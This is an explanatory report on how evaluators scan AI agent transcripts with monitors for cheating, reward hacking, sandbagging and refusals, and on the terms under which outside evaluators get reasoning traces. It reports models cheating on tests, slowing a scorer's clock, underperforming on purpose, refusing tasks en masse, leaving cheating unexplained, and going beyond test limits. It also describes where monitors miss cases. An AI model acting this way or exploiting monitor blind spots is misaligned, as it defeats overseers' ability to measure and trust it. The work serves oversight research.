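| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a leaked answer | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Did not | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

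The share of flags that are real is:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%

An evaluator who published the raw flags would report leaked answers in 5.85% of runs, almost six times the true rate. People therefore need to read the flagged transcripts, about 6.5 for each real case, which is still much less work than reading all 10,000. METR estimates that it can handle a false-positive rate of around 5% in a typical evaluation, which would mean about 40 false alarms in the 789 runs of its GPT-5 assessment.

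For rare and serious incidents, evaluators should usually accept more false alarms to get higher recall. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall to 98% and the false-positive rate to 10%. Reviewers must then read about 500 more transcripts to find eight more cases. The extra reading may not be worthwhile for minor rule-breaking, but it probably is if each case could be an attack on a real company.

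Estimating how often something happens requires both error rates. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers 8,600 transcripts of real coding work, is an example of a study with this aim: *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* was meant to find out how often undesirable behaviours occur in ordinary use. If nobody reviews the flags, the evaluator can correct for errors with this formula:

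true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the invented search, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. The result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were really 4% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would imply a true rate of 2.2%. Reviewing every flag removes the false positives, but the evaluator still has to divide the number of confirmed cases by the recall to account for those the scanner missed.

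Recall is hard to measure when cases are rare. Suppose evaluators label all 585 flagged transcripts and find 90 real cases, then label 500 of the 9,415 unflagged transcripts and find none. Finding none in 500 is still compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%, or about 56 missed cases in the whole unflagged group. Recall could then be as low as 90 out of 146, or 62%.

Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broader scanner, such as one that flags any internet use, and then having people label what it flags. This gives evaluators many more real cases for testing the narrower scanner. For behaviours that rarely occur, they can also use synthetic transcripts, although these may be easier or harder to classify than real ones.

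### UK AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts

UK AISI found its most serious problem without using a language model to read transcripts. It had tested nine models from two unnamed developers on 71 of its private cybersecurity exercises, with ten attempts at each. The researchers first read some failed transcripts from ten of the exercises and noticed the refusals and abandoned attempts.

UK AISI then counted messages and found that about 30% of the transcripts from one model, labelled B4, were roughly 800 messages long. In these transcripts, 95% of B4's messages were versions of the same refusal. B4 usually sent these refusals through the answer-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. UK AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused.

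The researchers used GPT-4.1 to check each message separately for less obvious signs of giving up, such as a statement that the task was impossible with the information provided. On ten unsolved tasks, 20% to 60% of the messages from three of the models contained such statements. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* also reports that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, even though their instructions required a tool call every turn.

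Scanning 90 transcripts for one statement cost about £30. Scanning all 6,390 would cost around £2,100 per statement at that rate, and perhaps less, because the 90 were failed attempts that had used their whole token budget. The researchers only spot-checked the results, so the scanner's error rates are unknown. The scans also didn't cover tool calls or reasoning traces, so they could not have been used to answer the question about leaked answers.

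The methods sometimes gave very different impressions. The scanner found almost nothing in the messages of B5, one of the newest models, but a keyword search found a standard refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%. Both results can be correct, because the scanner measured the share of messages that contained a statement, while the keyword search measured the share of transcripts in which a phrase appeared at least once. UK AISI recommends checking results by several methods, and this example shows that the unit of measurement matters too.

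### Searching for cheating

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a search that needed more context, because the same command can be legitimate in one task and cheating in another. Three language models each receive the transcript, the run's score, the intended solution, and a rubric with examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating on that benchmark. Each returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI counts an average confidence of at least 5 as a detection.

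CAISI deliberately started with reviewer models that flagged too much. Some flagged any internet search, for example, or any successful solution that differed from the expected one. People read the flags and used them to refine the rubric. Starting with too many flags makes sense because people can spot and correct false alarms, but they never see the cases that the models miss.

Giving the reviewer models the intended solution made them much more reliable, according to CAISI, especially on exercises where the designers had hidden the answer in an unusual place. CAISI also reduced false alarms by clarifying the agent's instructions for CVE-Bench. The original instructions prohibited looking up additional information about the vulnerability, but CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code and rewrote them to allow this. CAISI gives no figures for these improvements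 and no estimate of recall.

Averaging reduces the effect of occasional mistakes by one model, but it can also hide a correct detection. If one model rates cheating as certain, with a score of 10, and the other two find nothing and count as 0, the average is 3.3 and CAISI's threshold excludes the case. An evaluator looking for rare, serious incidents could instead review every run that any of the three models flags.

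Giving the models the score can help, because CAISI found that they struggled to tell from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded. But Yeadon and colleagues found that monitors overlooked errors after being told that an answer was correct, so it may be worth running the search both with and without the score.

In July 2026, UK AISI applied a similar monitor to its own cybersecurity evaluations. According to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model in the analysis attempted to cheat in some runs. The researchers present their results as lower bounds. They repeatedly adjusted the monitor to reduce false positives and estimated its miss rate on cases that people had found by hand. Those cases may be easier to spot than the rest, so the real miss rate may be higher than the estimate.

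Comparing models also requires the monitor to catch a similar share of each model's attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions that UK AISI classified as cheating, so a monitor might well miss more of its attempts than those of a model that explains its actions. Asking the agent afterwards can't replace searching the transcript, because when UK AISI asked, the models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time.

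### METR's labelled transcripts

To measure a monitor's errors, evaluators need transcripts in which they already know what happened. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 such transcripts from 21 models and 403 tasks. METR has published 7,179 of them and withheld the ones from tasks that aren't public.

People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts. They found unprompted reward hacking in 103 runs and confirmed that 1,014 runs were benign. METR couldn't find natural examples of serious sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, sabotage tasks or refuse them. Another model then edited the reasoning traces to remove mentions of the instructions. This produced 1,505 transcripts, although METR warns that the misbehaviour in them is often obvious.

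METR gave several models the same simple instructions and had them score each transcript from 0 to 10. GPT-5 was the best monitor overall. The table shows the best results. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a random real case a higher score than a random benign run, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Behaviour | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.96 | 87% |
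| Sandbagging | 0.91 | 78% |

These error rates are close to those in the invented search. If 1% of runs contained reward hacking, only about 15% of the monitor's flags would be correct, compared with about 64% in a test set with 103 reward hacks and 1,014 benign runs. An evaluator who relies on the precision from a test set with many known cases will therefore expect far too few false alarms in a real evaluation.

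Hiding the reasoning traces made little difference to detecting reward hacking, though METR had few such runs with visible reasoning. It made sandbagging noticeably harder to detect. The monitors did about as well with altered traces as with the originals, including when a language model had summarised the traces to half their length or less. This comes close to the comparison of summaries and full traces that outside evaluators need, and is mildly encouraging. But METR had told the summarising model to keep all the key information, and a provider's summary may leave some of it out.

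The monitors also made some surprising mistakes. In one run, the agent had to write a faster program and instead slowed down the clock that the scorer used. A monitor based on o4-mini gave this run a score of 0 for reward hacking and praised its legitimate optimisations. Most monitors rarely used scores between 0 and 10, which makes it hard to balance false alarms against recall by moving the threshold. METR had put little effort into improving the prompts and thinks better prompts, fine-tuning or stronger models would help.

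### Long transcripts and missing instructions

Language models often overlook details in the middle of a long text, so Dubois and colleagues recommend dividing long transcripts into parts. UK AISI got more reliable results when it switched its scanner from whole transcripts to single messages, but it doesn't say how much more reliable they were. According to Dubois and colleagues, it is still an open question how quickly a scanner's reliability falls as transcripts get longer.

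Scanning a transcript in parts raises the chance of a false alarm. If each transcript has 20 parts and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean parts, about 18% of clean transcripts will get at least one flag. Evaluators should therefore measure the false-positive rate for whole transcripts, even when the scanner reads them in parts.

A part may also lack the context that explains it. If the leap-year run is split between steps 5 and 6, one part shows the agent opening the reference solution and the next shows it writing a correct repair. Overlapping the parts would solve this. METR also repeats the transcript's first five messages in every part, so that the monitor always has the task instructions, which it needs to tell whether the agent was allowed to open the file.

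### Behaviours that nobody thought to ask about

A scanner for leaked answers will usually miss an agent deleting another user's files. An "other" category in the rubric can catch some unexpected behavior, and evaluators can run a broad scanner that looks for anything unusual. Neither replaces reading some transcripts without a fixed question, which is how Dubois and colleagues noticed the refusals in their own tests.

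Several search methods are better than one because they tend to miss different things. METR's monitors missed a few obvious reward hacks that METR later found by other methods. The overlap between two searches also roughly indicates how many cases both missed. Suppose a scanner finds 60 real cases, a keyword search finds 40, and 30 cases appear in both. The keyword search found half of the scanner's cases. If it also found half of all cases, there are about 80 in total, and the two searches together have found 70 of them. The true total is probably higher, because both methods are likely to miss subtle cases.

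Some behaviour may be impossible to detect from a single transcript. METR says that sophisticated sandbagging could look just like a weaker model's work, and advises against relying on transcript monitoring to catch it. Evaluators would need to compare the model's performance across tasks instead.

### When human labellers disagree

Validation treats the human labels as correct, but people often disagree about what they read. Dubois and colleagues think one careful person may be enough for objective questions, such as whether a tool call succeeded. For more subjective questions, such as whether a reply was harmful, they recommend several raters. Evaluators can then take a majority vote, have the raters discuss their differences, or use a statistical model that estimates each rater's tendencies.

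Simple agreement rates can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. Two people who each flag 5% of transcripts at random will agree on more than 90% of them, because both leave most transcripts unflagged. Measures such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for this by scoring perfect agreement as 1 and chance-level agreement as 0.

Disagreement can also show that the rubric is unclear. CAISI looked for cases where its reviewer models disagreed and used them to rewrite vague rules. In MALT, METR chose to count failed attempts as reward hacking. Another group could reasonably count only successful attempts and would get a different recall for the same monitor.

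Wrong labels also distort the measured error rates. Nobody has fully checked the 8,229 other transcripts in MALT that METR presumes to be benign, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. A perfect monitor would flag the mislabelled runs and so appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%, above the 5% that METR can handle. METR therefore reports its monitors' results only on transcripts that people have reviewed.

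## How outside evaluators obtain traces, and on what terms

Evaluators can run a scanner only on the text they have. For most leading models, outside evaluators get the full reasoning traces only if the developer agrees to share them. The developer usually sets conditions on who may read the traces, which tools they may use and what they may publish. Those conditions affect how much a reader of the final report can check.

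### Why developers withhold traces

OpenAI's main concern is that rivals will use the traces for distillation. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that a trace can contain information missing from the final answer, which makes it especially valuable as training data. OpenAI also treats distillation as a safety problem, because a distilled copy could have the original model's skill at cyberattacks without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists copying from reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of distillation in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

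OpenAI trained copies of the same pretrained student model with and without exact reasoning traces to measure how much cyber skill the traces add. The baseline runs used only what users can normally see, which is final answers, reasoning summaries and the agent's tool use. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, students trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than those trained on summaries, and still had an advantage after further reinforcement learning.

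The design is sensible, since the students differed only in their training data. But OpenAI ran the study itself and has a commercial interest in the result, and the news report doesn't include the size of the advantage.

Rivals do seem to want the traces. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI logged 16,000 requests aimed at its hidden reasoning in July 2026, from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI says that it has since strengthened its protections, and that the average success rate of such attempts in one internal test fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. It is much harder to show that a rival trained on stolen traces. Researchers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced reasoning strikingly similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on certain prompts, but they cautioned that this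 "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*

Traces can also contain private or unsafe text. The same researchers warned that exposed reasoning could reveal passwords and the keys programs use to log in to online services. An agent that reads a settings file may repeat a password from it while planning its next step, even if its final message to the user leaves it out. A model may also work through dangerous details before refusing a request.

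Another reason to withhold traces is to keep them reliable as evidence. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it argued that reasoning is useful for monitoring only if the developer doesn't train it to comply with content policies, and said it did not want to show users such unfiltered text. If customers could read a model's remarks about cheating, the developer would be under pressure to train the model not to make them, which might remove the remarks without stopping the cheating.

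These are good reasons not to publish every trace, but weaker reasons to refuse access to a small group of evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a copied model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains. A reviewer who reads a few hundred traces on a locked computer gives a rival very little. Evaluators also want the unpolished text, so showing it to them creates no pressure to tidy it up. Leaks remain a risk, especially when evaluators see records of how a developer trains its models.

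Developers could also alter the traces before releasing them. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) study ways to rewrite a trace so that it is less useful for training or carries a hidden mark that helps the developer prove copying. A rewritten trace might suit ordinary customers, but, like a summary, it may change the sentence that matters to an evaluator. An access agreement should therefore specify that the evaluator receives the original text.

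### What evaluators want to see and what they want to hide

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with the auditing organisation AVERI, argues that models now recognise tests so often that evaluators must assume this affects any result based only on outputs. Evaluators need raw reasoning to find a model's remarks about being tested. To repeat Apollo's experiment with o3, they also need to edit that reasoning, which an ordinary interface doesn't allow.

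Apollo asks for raw reasoning, permission to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own staff used in their safety tests, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

Apollo makes money from evaluations and would benefit from this rule. The rule is still reasonable, because it doesn't require a developer to build anything for outsiders that its own staff didn't have. It also requires the developer to explain any refusal, and only the developer knows what its internal tests involved. However, a developer could satisfy the rule by making its own tests less thorough.

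Some of this access carries risks. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had incidents in which a model went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. Such tests sometimes use models with lowered safeguards, so a developer can fairly ask how an evaluator will contain such a model before handing it over.

Evaluators have secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M what the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

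P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Evaluators often need raw reasoning that the developer wants to protect. The developer might also need the evaluator's secret test questions to reproduce a finding. A trace from a private test can be sensitive for both sides, since it consists of the developer's protected reasoning and often restates the evaluator's secret question.

Evaluators hide their questions partly to keep them out of training data. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may also be dangerous to release. Evaluators may want to hide the scoring method too, since a developer that knows it could build a model to score well on it. But when an evaluator tests a model through the developer's interface, the questions pass through the developer's computers. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as a reason the designers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private"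 set and withheld their most protected questions.

Bucknall and colleagues found that the evaluator's privacy is rarely considered in existing arrangements. They discuss cryptography and specialised hardware that could in principle let a test run without either side seeing the other's secrets. Actual evaluations of leading models have depended much more on contracts, locked rooms and trust.

### Five arrangements compared

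The table compares what evaluators saw in five cases, how they could work with it, and what they could tell the public. The fifth case is an agreement for work that has just begun.

| Arrangement | Records available | Tools and conditions | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, 2025 | The unredacted report | Written questions and staff interviews | METR's critique, including its view of the redactions |
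| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Raw reasoning | METR's standard agent harness | Three time-horizon estimates and examples of cheating |
| METR and Redwood Research's pilot at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Escorted work on site, on OpenAI's devices | A broad summary, with redactions that the evaluators could not disclose |
| UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Full reasoning traces | Only OpenAI's models could process the traces | Results in OpenAI's system card |
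| Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, and monitoring records | Six people for four months, with approved staff | Two reports, which can explain the effect of redactions |

Suppose an evaluator runs the leap-year task 200 times. In 12 runs, the agent identifies the file in its trace as the official solution before copying it. The evaluator wants to publish this finding, but the developer doesn't want the traces to become public.

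### Gated viewing

The simplest solution is for the evaluator to read the traces without publishing them. The developer turns on raw reasoning for the evaluator's accounts, the evaluator runs its own tasks, and its staff or monitors search the traces. The evaluator publishes the number of cases and perhaps a few approved excerpts. OpenAI's terms are similar, according to a summary by the marketing site Stan Ventures. Assessors may receive restricted reasoning traces "when appropriate", and OpenAI reviews their drafts for confidential information but not to influence their conclusions.

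In the leap-year example, a reader learns that someone outside the company counted 12 cases. The reader can check the arithmetic, the task and the rubric, but not whether the 12 traces contain what the evaluator says. Two evaluators with separate access could check each other's labels, so the reader would depend less on either one.

The tools evaluators may use on traces matter as much as permission to read them. According to Exame, UK AISI said that OpenAI's temporary request to use only OpenAI's models on the full traces made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The request is understandable, since feeding the traces to another company's model could give that company the text, but it meant AISI couldn't choose the monitor best suited to the job.

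When a developer insists on a particular monitor, its model's results may not be comparable with those of other models. Suppose two developers' models each commit violations in 10 of 100 runs. AISI checks the first model with its usual monitor, which catches 80% of violations, and the second with the monitor its developer requires, which catches 50%. AISI would then find eight violations by the first model and five by the second, and a reader could conclude that the second is safer. To avoid this, an evaluator could run the required monitor on both models, if the other developer allows it, or measure the required monitor's recall on known cases and report it with the result.

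The restriction may also expose the evaluator's methods. If the developer hosts the monitor, the evaluator's rubric passes through the developer's computers along with the traces. An evaluator could keep the rubric from the developer, and the traces from other AI companies, by running an open-weight monitor on a computer with no internet connection.

What readers learn also depends on who publishes the result. AISI's miss rates of 19% and 51% appeared in OpenAI's system card, which left out the number of records. A developer that publishes outside results itself could also leave out unwelcome ones, although OpenAI included some that disagreed with its own. OpenAI's biological tests found little progress since GPT-6 Astra, whereas Sequitur Research found large improvements, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

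### Redaction

An evaluator can show readers more by publishing the evidence with the sensitive parts removed. The evaluator drafts the report, the developer marks what it wants to remove, and they settle any disagreements. The evaluator then describes each gap. In the leap-year example, the report might print the agent's sentence about the official fix and replace the next two sentences with a note that they name an internal tool. Readers can see the part of the trace that supports the finding and judge whether the missing part could change its meaning.

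The description matters because readers can't allow for a gap they don't know about. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk gives a good example of such a description. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including a small amount it planned to remove before publication, and METR commented publicly on whether the removals were appropriate. For example, Anthropic told METR how much more computing power it had used for one model than for another, which supported its claim that the newer model was a modest step. The public could not have checked that claim.

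METR was reviewing Anthropic's own evidence and arguments, and it had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith. A reader can conclude that the redacted text contained nothing that METR thought would overturn the report, but not that METR would have reached the same conclusion from the original transcripts.

The pilot at OpenAI gave readers less information. METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page internal report, but they had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could not independently disclose the redactions, unlike in some earlier evaluations. The summary reports several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they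 had not verified the fixes.

The terms for Apollo's new assessment, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, are better on this point. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. For example, Apollo could write that it found signs of a behaviour, that it removed the examples at OpenAI's request, and that readers therefore cannot judge how clear the examples were.

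Evaluators and developers also negotiate timing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them. Such a delay is normal in computer security, where early publication can help attackers. A report that appears after the repairs may describe a system that no longer exists, so it should give the date of the version tested. In the pilot, METR and Redwood noted that they had assessed the monitoring system as it existed on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it.

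### Attestation

Some facts don't appear in any trace the evaluator can read. For example, even if a monitor finds no sign of hidden reasoning, the evaluator would still want to know whether the developer trained the model to avoid certain words. The developer can address such questions with an attestation, which is a formal statement that something is true.

Suppose an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo in conversation that one stage of training graded the reasoning traces. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish this based on the conversation alone. It first looks for independent evidence, such as the training records. If it finds none, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI provides one, Apollo may publish the information. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

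A reader of an attested claim can verify only that the company has committed itself to it, but this is still useful because a false formal statement can have consequences that a casual remark does not. METR used a similar list of assurances in its work on GPT-5. If a company refuses to attest to a claim, the refusal is harder to interpret, because the claim may be false, or it may be true but reveal something a competitor would like to know.

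Asking for attestations can also uncover honest mistakes. METR's follow-up questions about Anthropic's assurances helped Anthropic notice that its staff had miscommunicated about training methods that might make reasoning traces harder to monitor. But METR did not think its current practices would withstand a developer trying to game the review. Attestations are therefore best for facts that the evaluator could later check against records, even if it cannot publish those records.

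### Work on the developer's premises

A developer may let evaluators see much more if the records never leave its building. For their pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by staff, using OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". In return, they saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff.

Evaluators with access to the code can follow a lead and may discover that the harness never recorded some of the agents' actions, whereas those who receive a folder of traces can search only that folder. Broader access can change the findings, as in the Hugging Face investigation, where the investigators' conclusions changed after OpenAI supplied a much larger set of transcripts.

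An evaluator with permission to read every trace may still not have time to do so. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators at first had only two days on site, and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

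Evaluators who work on-site also lose most of their privacy. A developer that owns the computers could record every search, and an escort can see who the evaluators talk to. There is no evidence that OpenAI took advantage of this in the pilot. But a developer that knows which behaviour the evaluators are looking for could prepare its answers, or later train the model to do well on that test. Agreements could limit this risk by restricting who inside the company may see the evaluators' searches.

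A reader of the report can't repeat the evaluators' work, but can check whether they describe who chose the records, how much time they had and which requests the developer refused. A statement that they had "deep access" gives none of these details.

### The agreements of November 2026

In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. It includes protocols for on-site work, disputes, attestations, conflicts of interest and publication.

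Apollo will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. To answer the last question, Apollo needs to see the reasoning itself, not only the monitor's flags. OpenAI will provide monitoring systems and flagged behaviours. Apollo will also need unflagged runs or planted cases to measure what the monitor missed.

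METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample versions of the model saved during training, records of training and evaluation runs, and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope, which should let it draw random samples and calculate an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurred. That limit would apply only to this run. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A wider assessment of OpenAI's monitors depends on further negotiation.

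Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow this review with about eight weeks of work and broader access in early 2027.

Goodfire will study models' internals during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to an audit.

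Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

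The restriction on staff matters because employees know which records exist, and an evaluator can ask for a log only if somebody mentions it. An employee may not want to mention one with the company listening. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, said outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left, although Altman had already promised much more.

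Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an independent investigation would give the company less control over what investigators see. That is true of a full audit, but the narrower agreements can still produce good evidence if the reports state their limits. None of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so a favourable result from any of them does not show that it does.

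### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The article doesn't mention reasoning traces, and a developer can document a test without showing an outsider the full record.

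The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific but voluntary. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, or they can show compliance in another way. According to Apollo, "adequate access" for in-house evaluators under the Code's appendix 3.4 includes the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations and other internal data. Other parts of the appendix require evaluations to have high scientific and technical rigour and to use methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for example by sandbagging.

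The words "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave much to judgement. Apollo wants EU guidelines to state the minimum access that outside evaluators should get, including access to raw reasoning. Without such guidelines, a developer could argue that summaries are adequate for a particular test. An evaluator would then have to show that they aren't, which is difficult when only the developer can compare the summaries with the originals.

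In the United States, the commitments behind these arrangements are mostly voluntary. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither the accord nor Altman's pledge of employee-like access is legally enforceable. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also describes the company's agreements with both government institutes as voluntary. Even a government evaluator may therefore need the developer's consent to read a raw trace, and the developer can change the conditions with each model.
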